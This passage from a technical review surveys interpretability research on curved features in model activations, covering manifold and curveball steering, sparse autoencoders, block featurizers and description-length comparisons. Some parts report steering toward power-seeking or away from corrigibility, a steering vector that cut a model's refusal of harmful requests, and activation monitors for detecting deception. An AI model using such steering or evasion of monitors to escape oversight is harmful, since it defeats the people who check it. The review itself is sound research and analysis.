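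Wide predictions can also occur naturally. When the numbers in a prompt switched abruptly from a mean of 300 to a mean of 700, the predicted mean adjusted quickly, but the prediction widened and took about 300 tokens to narrow again. The straight path is wrong for producing a confident prediction of 500, but it may pass close to states that the model enters when its predictions are uncertain.

### Days, months, letters and ages

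Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, extended the comparison to four concepts in Llama 3.1 8B. They prompted the model with questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. They averaged the layer-28 activations for each answer and fitted a spline through the averages. They fitted a second curve to the model's output probabilities for the same answers.

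The table shows that distances along the two curves were closely related. For every pair of values, the researchers then replaced activations with 50 points along either the spline or a straight line. The last two columns show how far the outputs deviated from the curve of natural outputs, summed along the path.

| Concept | Correlation with output distance, along the spline | Correlation, straight line | Deviation, spline steering | Deviation, straight steering |
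|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 | 5.21 | 13.49 |

Steering along the spline moved probability from Monday to Tuesday, then to Wednesday. Along the straight line, it jumped between non-adjacent days, and unrelated tokens sometimes became more likely than any single day.

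They also worked backwards from outputs, searching for activations that would produce a smooth sequence of them. The search was not constrained to follow the spline, but the paths it found matched the spline with an R² of 0.47 to 0.78, against 0.23 to 0.42 for straight lines. This is better evidence that the curve matters to the model than the deviation scores are, which partly favour the spline by design. The spline passes through the average activation for every intermediate value, and the score compares the outputs with a curve through the average outputs for the same values. Any path through those average activations should therefore score well near each of them.

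Gupta and colleagues found that the model responds sharply to changes between the averages for neighbouring weekdays and barely at all to changes near each average, so the weekday result may reflect discrete states rather than a continuum. They also steered by adding the difference between two points on the curve, which keeps the rest of the activation that outright replacement would discard.

The approach also works in two dimensions. Wurgaft and colleagues placed arbitrary words on a 5 × 5 grid and prompted the model with random walks across it. After fitting a surface to the activations, they could change the model's row with little change to its column. In a small network that predicts video of a car in a valley, straight steering produced a blurred car at intermediate positions, while steering along the curve moved the car smoothly uphill.

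All these concepts have a known order, and the language-model tests cover only the next token. Both paths also end at the same activation, so the choice between them matters little if the goal is only to change Tuesday to Friday. Wurgaft and colleagues leave refusal, sycophancy and longer outputs to future work.

### Curveball steering

Raval, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Curveball Steering*, tried curved paths on broader behaviours. Their method uses polynomial kernel principal component analysis (kernel PCA), which starts from the formula

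k(x, y) = (x·y + γ)^p

with p equal to 2 or 3. For p = 2 and activations with two coordinates, this number equals the dot product of two longer lists, which contain x₁², x₂², x₁x₂, x₁ and x₂ with fixed weights, plus a constant. Kernel PCA finds the main directions of variation among the longer lists without having to write them out. Steering then takes four steps:

1. Compute the kernel PCA coordinates of the training activations, average them for each of the two classes, and take the direction from one average to the other.
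2. Compute the coordinates of the current activation and add α times that direction.
3. Find an activation that approximately has the new coordinates.
4. Add back the part of the original activation that the kernel PCA coordinates had failed to capture.

A straight line in these coordinates usually corresponds to a curve in activation space. With p = 1 the products disappear, and the method becomes steering with ordinary PCA.

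This does not guarantee that the path stays on the data. For the two points 90 degrees apart on the circle, the halfway list in the full p = 2 space doesn't belong to any point. The point whose list comes closest is (0.5, 0.5), where straight steering also ends up. Any tendency to stay near the data must therefore come from dropping the minor directions and from the approximate inverse in step 3.

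Raval and colleagues tested Llama-3.2-1B and Phi-3.5-mini, both trained to follow instructions. For the first four concepts, the table shows the increase, in percentage points, in the probability of choosing the matching answer to a two-option question. For the other four, it shows the increase in a 0-to-100 score that another language model gave to free-form answers. Corrigibility here means accepting correction by humans.

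| Concept | Phi, linear | Phi, Curveball | Llama, linear | Llama, Curveball |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-awareness | 0.6 | 25.4 | 14 | 24 |
| Wealth-seeking | 2.3 | 6.7 | 15 | 28 |
| Power-seeking | 2.9 | 14.9 | 16 | 47 |
| Corrigibility | 2.1 | 93.4 | 21 | 17 |
| Humour | 85 | 75 | 54.9 | 28.2 |
| Rudeness | 61 | 100 | 85.7 | 26.1 |
| Excitement | 90 | 90 | 41.4 | 37.9 |
| Sadness | 85 | 100 | 15.4 | 19.5 |

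Curveball beat linear steering in seven of the eight comparisons on two-option questions. On free-form answers it won three, tied one and lost four, including a large loss on rudeness in Llama. Raval and colleagues say their method "consistently" outperforms linear steering, but the free-form results don't support that.

They attribute the gains to curvature, which they measure by dividing the length of the shortest path along a surface learned from the activations by the straight-line distance. They report many ratios well above one. But they measure the straight line in an autoencoder's compressed coordinates, while the length of the path depends on how the decoder stretches those coordinates. A flat decoder that doubled every distance would give a ratio of two everywhere, so a ratio above one does not establish curvature. The measure also lengthens paths through regions with little data.

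An experiment with artificial data supports the link more directly. The researchers placed two classes on patches of a sphere of radius 10/κ and varied κ from 0.1 to 20. The two methods performed similarly for κ below 2, but linear steering broke down above about 8. Some of that breakdown is due to step size, since steering strengths went up to 20 and the smallest sphere had a radius of only 0.5.

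For their real activations, they suggest checking whether Curveball moves an activation further when its target is further away. In the three two-option tasks where Curveball did better on Llama, the rank correlation between the two distances was 0.38 to 0.54. For corrigibility, where it did worse, the correlation was −0.42. For the four free-form traits, it was below 0.15. *PersonaManifold* (2026) recommends a similar check for personas, which compares the length of the path along the data with that of the straight line. Curved steering should help where the path along the data is much longer, since the two paths nearly coincide elsewhere.

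### Steering inside a block

A block-sparse featurizer (BSF) offers another way to stay close to the data, because it gives each concept a subspace to steer within. Fel and colleagues trained Grassmannian BSFs on SDXL, a text-to-image model. They prompted it for a pretzel and ran four denoising steps while holding the pretzel block at a chosen point. Different points in the block's 16 dimensions produced pretzels with different twists and braids.

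The activations inside a block gather on a curved shape instead of filling the subspace, so the researchers fitted a Kohonen map to them, a flat grid that bends to follow the points while keeping neighbouring positions close together. Setting the block to each grid position in turn produced sheets of images showing hats, men and cups of coffee. Neighbouring hats had similar brims and crowns, but the grid's two axes had no simple meaning.

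Fel and colleagues present their results as pictures, without scores. They do not report how often the images degrade or whether a straight path through the same block would have done worse.

*Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) measures steering, but it compares blocks with single atoms, not curved paths with straight ones. Its model turns camera images, an instruction and a robot's state into movements. The researchers told the robot to pick up one of two objects, then changed as few features as possible to make it reach for the other. They also swapped in whole activations, and recovery is the share of that swap's effect that the chosen features reproduce.

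| What the researchers changed | Blocks needed | Recovery, blocks | SAE atoms needed | Recovery, SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The word for the object, layer 3 | 2.15 | 83.8% | 3.50 | 81.9% |
| Image patches, layer 7 | 20.40 | 84.6% | 36.25 | 97.3% |
| The position that controls the action, layer 23 | 1.00 | 99.7% | 1.00 | 98.2% |

Each block has three coordinates, so 20.4 blocks amount to about 61 numbers, compared with 36 for the SAE. Blocks give researchers a shorter list of features to inspect, but steering with them was not clearly better here.

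### Curvature in the model's response

Straight steering can also fail because the model's response bends sharply as the steering vector changes, which can happen even when the activations lie on a straight line. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues, 2026) measures this bending with the steering Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss with respect to the steering vector. The loss is −log p(y), where y is a token that signals the desired behaviour, such as "Great" for positive sentiment. The paper calls the directions with the largest second derivatives, positive or negative, sharp.

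The experiments covered three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on sentiment, sycophancy, toxicity and refusal, at three layers each. The 15 sharpest directions contained only 1–5% of the squared length of the ordinary difference-of-means vector. Steering with that part alone pushed 53–100% of inputs away from the intended behaviour across the 36 combinations of model, task and layer. However, random vectors did the same to 60–86% of inputs in most conditions, and only 17 of the 36 rates are above that range. The evidence that sharp directions reverse behaviour is therefore much stronger for some tasks, such as refusal in Llama and Qwen, than for others.

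Removing the sharp part gave clearer results. The cleaned vector pointed almost the same way as the original, with a cosine above 0.974, but did better in all 25 comparisons on generated text. Without steering, Qwen2.5-7B refused 78% of harmful requests. The original vector was meant to raise this rate but lowered it to 36–44% at the layers tested, while the cleaned vector raised it to 88–98%. Removing too much can hurt, though. For sycophancy in Llama, removing five directions worked best and removing 25 was worse.

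These 15 sharp directions overlapped with the 15 directions in which activations vary most about as little as random subspaces would, with an average cosine of 0.077. Wurgaft and colleagues attribute the erratic side effects of straight steering to the curved shape of the data, while Azizi and colleagues attribute them to the curved loss. The cleaned vector is still fixed and straight, so its success suggests that refusal or sentiment steering can be fixed without bending the path.

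The two accounts do meet in the mathematics. The part of the Hessian that usually dominates is the average over inputs of

Jᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)J

multiplied by α². J and p mean the same as in Shafran and Geva's formula for the effect of steering. For a vector v, the product of vᵀ, this matrix and v is the square of the factor they call capacity. Wurgaft and colleagues use nearly the same matrix, restricted to the tokens of one concept, to measure distance in activation space by how much the output changes. By that measure a step along a sharp direction is long, so the shortest path between two activations tends to avoid it. A direct test would compare a cleaned straight vector with a curved path on the same concept.

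### Reading a curved feature

Curvature is a smaller obstacle to probing than to steering. On a circle of seven evenly spaced weekdays, a linear probe that points at Monday gives 1 for Monday and 0.62 for its neighbours, so a threshold of 0.8 picks out Monday exactly. Two linear probes at right angles form a subspace probe, which captures the whole feature because a researcher can calculate the angle from the two coordinates.

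Sarfati and colleagues found the same thing for their curve of means. They trained nine linear probes, one for each mean, which identified the correct mean with 87% accuracy at the first layer and 99% at the last. The probes' weights changed smoothly from one mean to the next, so the researchers could estimate the probe for 350 from the probes for 300 and 400. But a probe that separated 300 from 350 was less useful for pairs further along the curve. They also steered by moving smoothly from one probe's weights to the next, which preserved the spread of the prediction between about 300 and 500 but not beyond. This shows that directions that work well for reading a value may not work well for setting it.

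Some questions need a nonlinear probe. For example, no straight line separates Monday, Wednesday and Friday from the other four days on the circle. A small neural network could easily learn this grouping from the angle in the activation, even if no later layer of the model calculates it. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) makes the general point that such a probe's success may reflect its own power rather than the representation. Changing the activation and checking whether the behaviour changes as expected is a stronger test, for linear probes as well.

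Nonlinear probes often bring little in practice:

- *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) compared probes for social bias in 72 settings with 300 examples each. The median AUROC was 0.068 lower for a kernel probe than for a linear one, and 0.015 lower for a small neural network. The network gained more than 0.005 in only four settings, and the kernel probe never did.
- *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?* (2026) found that nonlinear probes raised accuracy without changing the conclusions.
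- *Extracting Persona Subspaces Through Iterative Nullspace Projection For Modulation* (2026) used both kinds of probe to find subspaces for steering. They worked about equally well, except that the nonlinear probe was about 50% better at amplifying a Chinese persona.

Small samples explain part of this. An activation with 4,096 coordinates has about 8.4 million squares and pairwise products, too many for a probe to fit with a few hundred examples. A three-dimensional subspace has only six. Finding a small subspace first and fitting a nonlinear probe inside it is therefore more promising than fitting one to the whole activation. Blocks provide such subspaces. In the robot model, they predicted variables such as the gripper's state better than single atoms did, especially from the middle layers onwards. Some of that advantage exists because a block gives the probe three numbers instead of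 one.

### Where two strata meet

A spline, a Kohonen grid and kernel PCA each fit one shape with a fixed number of coordinates. At a junction between strata, such as the point where the needle meets the paper, the number of directions in which the data vary changes. Even a tiny step along a steering vector that moves activations across the paper would push an activation on the needle off the data. A smooth curve fitted across the junction would round off the corner and miss the data there.

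Suppose someone steers from a point on the needle, one unit above the paper, to a point on the paper one unit from the junction. The straight path has length 1.41, and its midpoint is half a unit from both the needle and the paper. A path that stays on the data has to go down to the junction and then out along the paper, a distance of 2, which means switching off the needle's sparse feature completely before switching on the paper's. If the two features could occur together, the straight midpoint would be an ordinary activation and the detour would be unnecessary. The right path therefore depends on which feature combinations the network produces, as well as on how each stratum curves.

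Probes have a related problem when they are trained only on the paper. The training data don't vary along the needle, so they don't determine a probe's weight in that direction. With the usual penalty on large weights, that weight stays at zero. The probe then gives the same output for every point on the needle, even though it could look reliable throughout its training data.

Raval and colleagues found a hint of such a change in Llama. They divided the activations for corrigibility into clusters and computed a separate steering vector for each. These vectors differed substantially from the overall steering vector and fell into groups. Clusters on different strata would produce this pattern, but so would clusters on a single curved surface. Estimating the local dimension of each cluster would help distinguish these cases. If the dimensions differed, a sensible method would first identify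 an activation's stratum, then steer only along directions available there. Steering towards the centre of a region in a mixture of factor analyzers also chooses a region first, but it can still cross the empty space between regions.

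## How can the rival models be compared on the same activations?

Sparse autoencoders, block-sparse featurizers (BSFs) and mixtures of factor analyzers (MFAs) describe activations so differently that it is hard to score them on one scale. Reconstruction error mostly favors larger models. Counting the bits each model needs to describe an activation is fairer, but the result depends on how one counts the bits for each part. The published measures of interpretability and geometry also have problems, so a convincing comparison would need several tests on the same activations.

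### Why reconstruction error cannot decide

Fel and colleagues trained 288 featurizers on DINOv3 activations, using blocks of one direction as the SAE baseline. Reconstruction improved with wider dictionaries, more active blocks and larger blocks. But a single block with as many directions as the activation space has dimensions would reconstruct the activations perfectly without explaining them. Larger blocks outperformed single directions most in small dictionaries, because a wide dictionary can cover one feature with several small blocks. Dictionary size therefore partly determines which model looks better.

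A model can also have low error when its parts are wrong. For example, its atoms may mix several features, as Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe, or it may scatter a manifold across many atoms, which led Bhalla and colleagues to measure how well a model captures manifolds separately from its error.

Different measures of accuracy can also disagree. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained JumpReLU SAEs on every layer of the language model Qwen3-1.7B, with about 16,000 or 65,000 atoms and a target L0 of 80 or 160. Doubling L0 barely changed the variance explained but generally improved the model's predictions when reconstructions replaced the activations. On attention layer outputs, the larger SAEs preserved the model's predictions less reliably than the smaller ones at the same L0. An SAE can therefore score badly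 because it is difficult to train, rather than because its assumptions about the activations are wrong.

It also isn't obvious how accurately a model needs to reconstruct the activations. Fel and colleagues rounded DINOv3 activations more and more coarsely and gave the results to fixed linear probes for three tasks. Image classification and segmentation hardly suffered until the rounded activations retained only about 80% of the variance. Depth estimation needed about 90% of the variance to keep 95% of its accuracy. Reconstruction more accurate than this may capture detail that the task doesn't use.

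### Counting bits

The minimum description length principle prefers the model that lets someone transmit the data in the fewest bits at a fixed accuracy. For a BSF with G blocks, k of them active, Fel and colleagues add up four costs per activation:

log₂ C(G, k) + coefficients + residual + dictionary/N

The first term is the code length needed to list which blocks are active. The coefficients are the coordinates inside those blocks, and the residual is the difference between the activation and its reconstruction. The receiver also needs the dictionary, but only once, so its code length is spread over the N activations.

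Suppose a BSF has 8,192 blocks of four directions each and activates 16 blocks. Identifying the active blocks takes log₂ C(8192, 16), or about 164 bits. For an SAE with the same number of vectors (32,768) and active coefficients (64), identifying the active vectors takes log₂ C(32768, 64), or about 664 bits. The BSF saves about 500 bits because each block label identifies four directions.

This calculation assumes that every combination of atoms is equally likely. If the SAE's 64 active atoms always came in 16 fixed groups of four, a code that used these groups would also need only 164 bits. Part of the gap therefore comes from ignoring which atoms occur together, and Bhalla and colleagues' Ising method could recover some of that information.

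The other three terms can change which model needs fewer bits. A coefficient with variance σ² takes ½ log₂(σ²/δ) bits, where δ is the tolerated error, or zero bits if σ² is below δ. If σ² is 16 times δ, each coefficient takes two bits, so 64 coefficients take 128 bits in either model. But if the features are one-dimensional and the SAE needs only 16 atoms, it uses 196 bits for its index and 32 for its coefficients, for a total of 228. The BSF uses 164 bits for its index and 32 for the 16 useful coordinates. If the 48 spare coordinates take one bit each, its total is 244, so the SAE needs fewer bits unless the spare coordinates reduce the residual enough to make up the difference.

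Applying the same formula to each direction of the remaining error gives the number of bits needed for the residual. Halving the error in all 768 directions of a DINOv3 activation saves up to 384 bits, so a modest improvement in reconstruction can save more bits than a large reduction in the index. The dictionary matters mainly in tests with few activations. Both dictionaries in the example contain about 25 million free parameters, which add about 250 bits per activation when a million activations share them and 0.4 bits when a billion do.

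On DINOv3, at 80% of variance explained, Grassmannian BSFs with blocks of several directions gave shorter descriptions than single directions did at every dictionary width and sparsity level tested. The best block size was two to four, and it fell as dictionaries grew. For Vanilla BSFs the best size was one to three, so single directions were sometimes better. Fel and colleagues caution that the differences near the best block size were small, and trust only the direction of the effect.

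Their comparison also differs from the worked example in keeping the number of blocks fixed as the blocks grow. A BSF with four-dimensional blocks therefore has four times as many vectors and active coefficients as the SAE it is compared with. The index is the same length for both, so the BSF can do better only by leaving a smaller residual. A stricter test would compare the best SAE of any size with the best BSF of any size.

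Fel and colleagues did not calculate the description length of an MFA, but published figures for layer 6 of Gemma 2 2B allow a rough estimate. The largest MFA that Shafran and colleagues trained has 32,000 regions with 11 vectors each, and its squared error is 35% higher than the SAE's. Suppose the SAE activates 60 of its 65,536 atoms, both models' errors are spread evenly over the 2,304 dimensions, and the description length of each dictionary is divided among 100 million activations.

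| Bits per activation | SAE | MFA |
|---|---|---|
| Listing the active atoms or region | 688 | 15 |
| Share of the dictionary | 20 | 108 |
| Extra residual | 0 | up to 500 |
| Total before coefficients | 708 | up to 623 |

The SAE's description must also include 60 coefficients, against ten for the MFA, though a better code for its active atoms would shorten the largest part of that description. The estimate is too rough to determine which model gives the shorter description, but it shows that the model with the larger error may be the one that does.

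### The interpretability fraction

Shafran and colleagues compared MFAs and SAEs on a different measure, the interpretability fraction. They wrote each reconstruction as a sum of vectors and had judges mark each vector as interpretable or not. The fraction is the total length of the interpretable vectors divided by the total length of all the vectors. On 50 activations per method, MFAs averaged 0.96 and SAEs averaged 0.29.

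An MFA reconstruction has two parts, the region's centre and the local offset, whereas an SAE reconstruction has one for every active atom. If the centre is three times as long as the offset, recognizing the centre alone gives a score of 0.75. K-means, which uses only the nearest centre, would score 1 on every activation in a recognizable cluster, despite reconstructing worse than an MFA. The measure therefore rewards coarse descriptions. Counting the reconstruction error as another uninterpretable part would partly correct this.

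The judges also applied different tests. For SAEs, a language model decided whether an existing description of each atom related to the text. For the MFA's offsets, graduate students looked at the ten nearest and ten farthest points in the region's subspace. They marked the offset as interpretable if the activation shared a concept with its neighbours that was weak or absent in the distant points. The students could therefore look for a theme in the examples, while the language model had to use a description written in advance. The language model agreed fairly well with human annotators, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.61, but this shows only that it applied the SAE test reliably.

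Dictionary size explains less of the gap. The MFAs in this test had about 8,000 regions, or about 88,000 vectors including the centres, and the Gemma SAE in the reconstruction test had 65,536 atoms. The models differed more in reconstruction error. The 8,000-region MFA had 51% more error than the SAE at layer 6 of Gemma and 34% more at layer 22 of Llama, but only 2% more at layer 18 of Gemma. On two of those three layers, the MFA's description was easier to interpret partly because it covered less of the activation.

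### What SAEs leave unexplained

Researchers call the part of activations that SAEs miss "dark matter". If this error came from curved features, it would be evidence against the linear picture. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) fits a linear map that predicts the error vector from the activation, and calls the predictable part linear error and the rest nonlinear error. The map explained between 15% and 72% of the error's variance, depending on the SAE.

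At a fixed L0, larger dictionaries had less linear error, but the nonlinear error stayed roughly constant in the middle layers of Gemma 2 2B and 9B and fell only slightly in other layers. A slower encoder that chooses atoms step by step reduced the total unexplained variance by 3% to 5% but left the nonlinear error almost unchanged, so weak encoders are probably not the main cause of that error. New SAEs trained on the nonlinear error left 59% of its variance unexplained, against 54% for those trained on the linear error, and their atoms were about five percentage points less interpretable.

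Curved features would produce nonlinear error. If eight atoms cover a circle and only one can be active at a time, the SAE misses 5% of the variance, and a linear map can predict only 5% of that error. But doubling the number of atoms would cut the error to about a quarter, so the nonlinear error wouldn't stay constant if a growing SAE kept adding atoms to the same curve. It could stay constant if the extra atoms went to rare features instead, which the scaling model of Michaud and colleagues allows. Straight features can also cause nonlinear error, because an SAE with a limited L0 drops a weak feature on some tokens and keeps it on others, and no linear map can reproduce that switching.

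Later work has not settled the cause. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) applies the same split to Gemma 2 9B SAEs trained on clinical text. These SAEs had less error than general-purpose ones, and a larger share of it was nonlinear. This suggests that much of the linear error comes from ordinary features that an SAE could learn if its atoms were allocated differently. But learning those features would raise the nonlinear share whatever the remaining error is, so the cause of that error is still unknown.

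*The Geometric Wall* (2026) makes a more direct case for curvature. Sums of a few atoms are flat, while a curved manifold bends away from its tangent plane in proportion to its curvature and the squared distance from the point of tangency. The paper finds that reconstruction improves more slowly with SAE size in a model's middle and final layers, where measured curvature is high. Of four geometric measures, curvature best predicted this rate, but all four vary together, so the comparison can't separate the effect of curvature from that of dimension. Curvature causes lasting error only when a manifold bends through more dimensions than the active atoms can span, so three atoms can still reconstruct a circle exactly.

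### A direct test for strata

Sun, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Sparsification and Reconstruction from the Perspective of Representation Geometry*, tried to detect strata with a method called SAEMA. They collected activations for nine concepts, such as months and planets, from GPT-2, Pythia-70M and Gemma 2 2B. They added increasing amounts of random noise, encoded the noisy activations with an SAE, and arranged the codes in a table with one row per atom and one column per token. The rank of this table is the number of independent directions its columns span. For months in GPT-2, the rank rose from 146 without noise to 360 with the most noise, and it also rose for every other concept and model. Sun and colleagues conclude that the representations form a stratified manifold, because they expect the rank to stay constant on a single manifold.

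The rank of a table of codes is not a reliable guide to the shape of the data. Points along a straight line through the origin form a manifold and give a table of rank one, but adding independent noise to every point raises the rank to the full dimension. Noise also activates extra atoms, so the rank of the codes tends to rise whatever the shape of the data. The set of all matrices does divide into strata by rank, but a whole table of codes is only one point in that set, and its stratum doesn't show how individual activations are arranged.

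The counting rule also limits the rank. It discards roughly the smallest quarter of the table's non-negligible singular values, which measure variation along its main directions, so the rank can reach only about three quarters of the number of tokens. The reported figures imply that the 60 month prompts have eight token positions each in GPT-2 and Pythia, or 480 tokens in total. Three quarters of 480 is 360, exactly where the rank stops in both models. In any case, the number of active atoms already divides an SAE's codes into strata, so a useful test would have to examine the network's activations instead.

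Sun and colleagues also claim that separating clusters of codes causes better reconstruction. When they shifted the clusters for months, weekdays and chemical elements, larger shifts went with lower reconstruction error and greater distances between clusters. For months in GPT-2, the error fell from 58.1 to 48.7 as the average distance between cluster centres grew from 11.3 to 16.0. Across the three SAEs, the correlation between distance and error ranged from −0.89 to −0.97.

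Step size is another possible explanation for both trends. The pseudocode takes ten random steps and keeps the version with the lowest loss, which includes the reconstruction error. Longer steps tend to push cluster centres apart, and they also let the search reach codes further from the starting point. Nothing in the procedure keeps the shifted codes sparse. The results omit the SAE's original error, so they don't show whether shifting the codes improved on it. A better test of causation would compare shifts of equal length that do and don't increase the separation.

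### An experiment that could tell the models apart

A fair comparison would use one layer of one language model and give every method the same training text. The candidates would be an SAE, a BSF, an MFA and a hybrid that picks a region and then adds features. The comparison would use separate texts for choosing settings and for final scoring.

1. Match the bits. Researchers would train each model at many sizes and compare the versions with equal description length. Each model would get a code for its active parts that takes account of which ones occur together, so that an SAE isn't charged for ignoring its own structure. The scores would include both variance explained and the loss in the language model's predictions.
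2. Hold out combinations. The training text could include French stories and English contracts but no French contracts. A model that adds features should handle French contracts using parts it has already learned, while an MFA has no region for them.
3. Make artificial data from every rival. Fel and colleagues' synthetic test used only sums of manifolds, which suits BSFs. Researchers could instead fit all four models to real activations, generate artificial activations from each one, and train all four on each artificial set. If BSFs won even on data from a fitted MFA, their win on real activations would mean little.
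4. Change one property at a time. Researchers would swap the atoms, block coordinates or region for one property between two inputs, then check that the output changes as expected and other properties stay the same. Unlike the MFAs in the localization benchmark, the models would not train on the test's own examples.

| If activations are mostly | Shortest description | Error on French contracts |
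|---|---|---|
| Sums of single directions | SAE | Low for the SAE and the BSF |
| Sums of multidimensional features | BSF | Lowest for the BSF |
| Points in separate regions | MFA | High for every model |

Splitting each model's error into linear and nonlinear parts would also test one explanation of the dark matter. If multidimensional features cause the nonlinear error, that error should shrink when blocks replace single atoms at the same number of bits. To compare interpretability, every method could supply a description of the same length, and the same judges could try to pick out the matching text from several candidates.

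"Interpretability team priorities update" (Jack Lindsey, December 2026) says that Anthropic's interpretability team is shifting its focus from fully explaining neural networks to safety work that can be useful within 18 months. Tools that translate internal activity into text are already becoming the basis of monitors that Anthropic runs in production, though the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The comparison should therefore also test practical usefulness on a monitoring task, such as detecting deception in kinds of conversation that were absent from training. An ordinary linear probe should be the baseline, since the model with the shortest description might still do no better than the probe.
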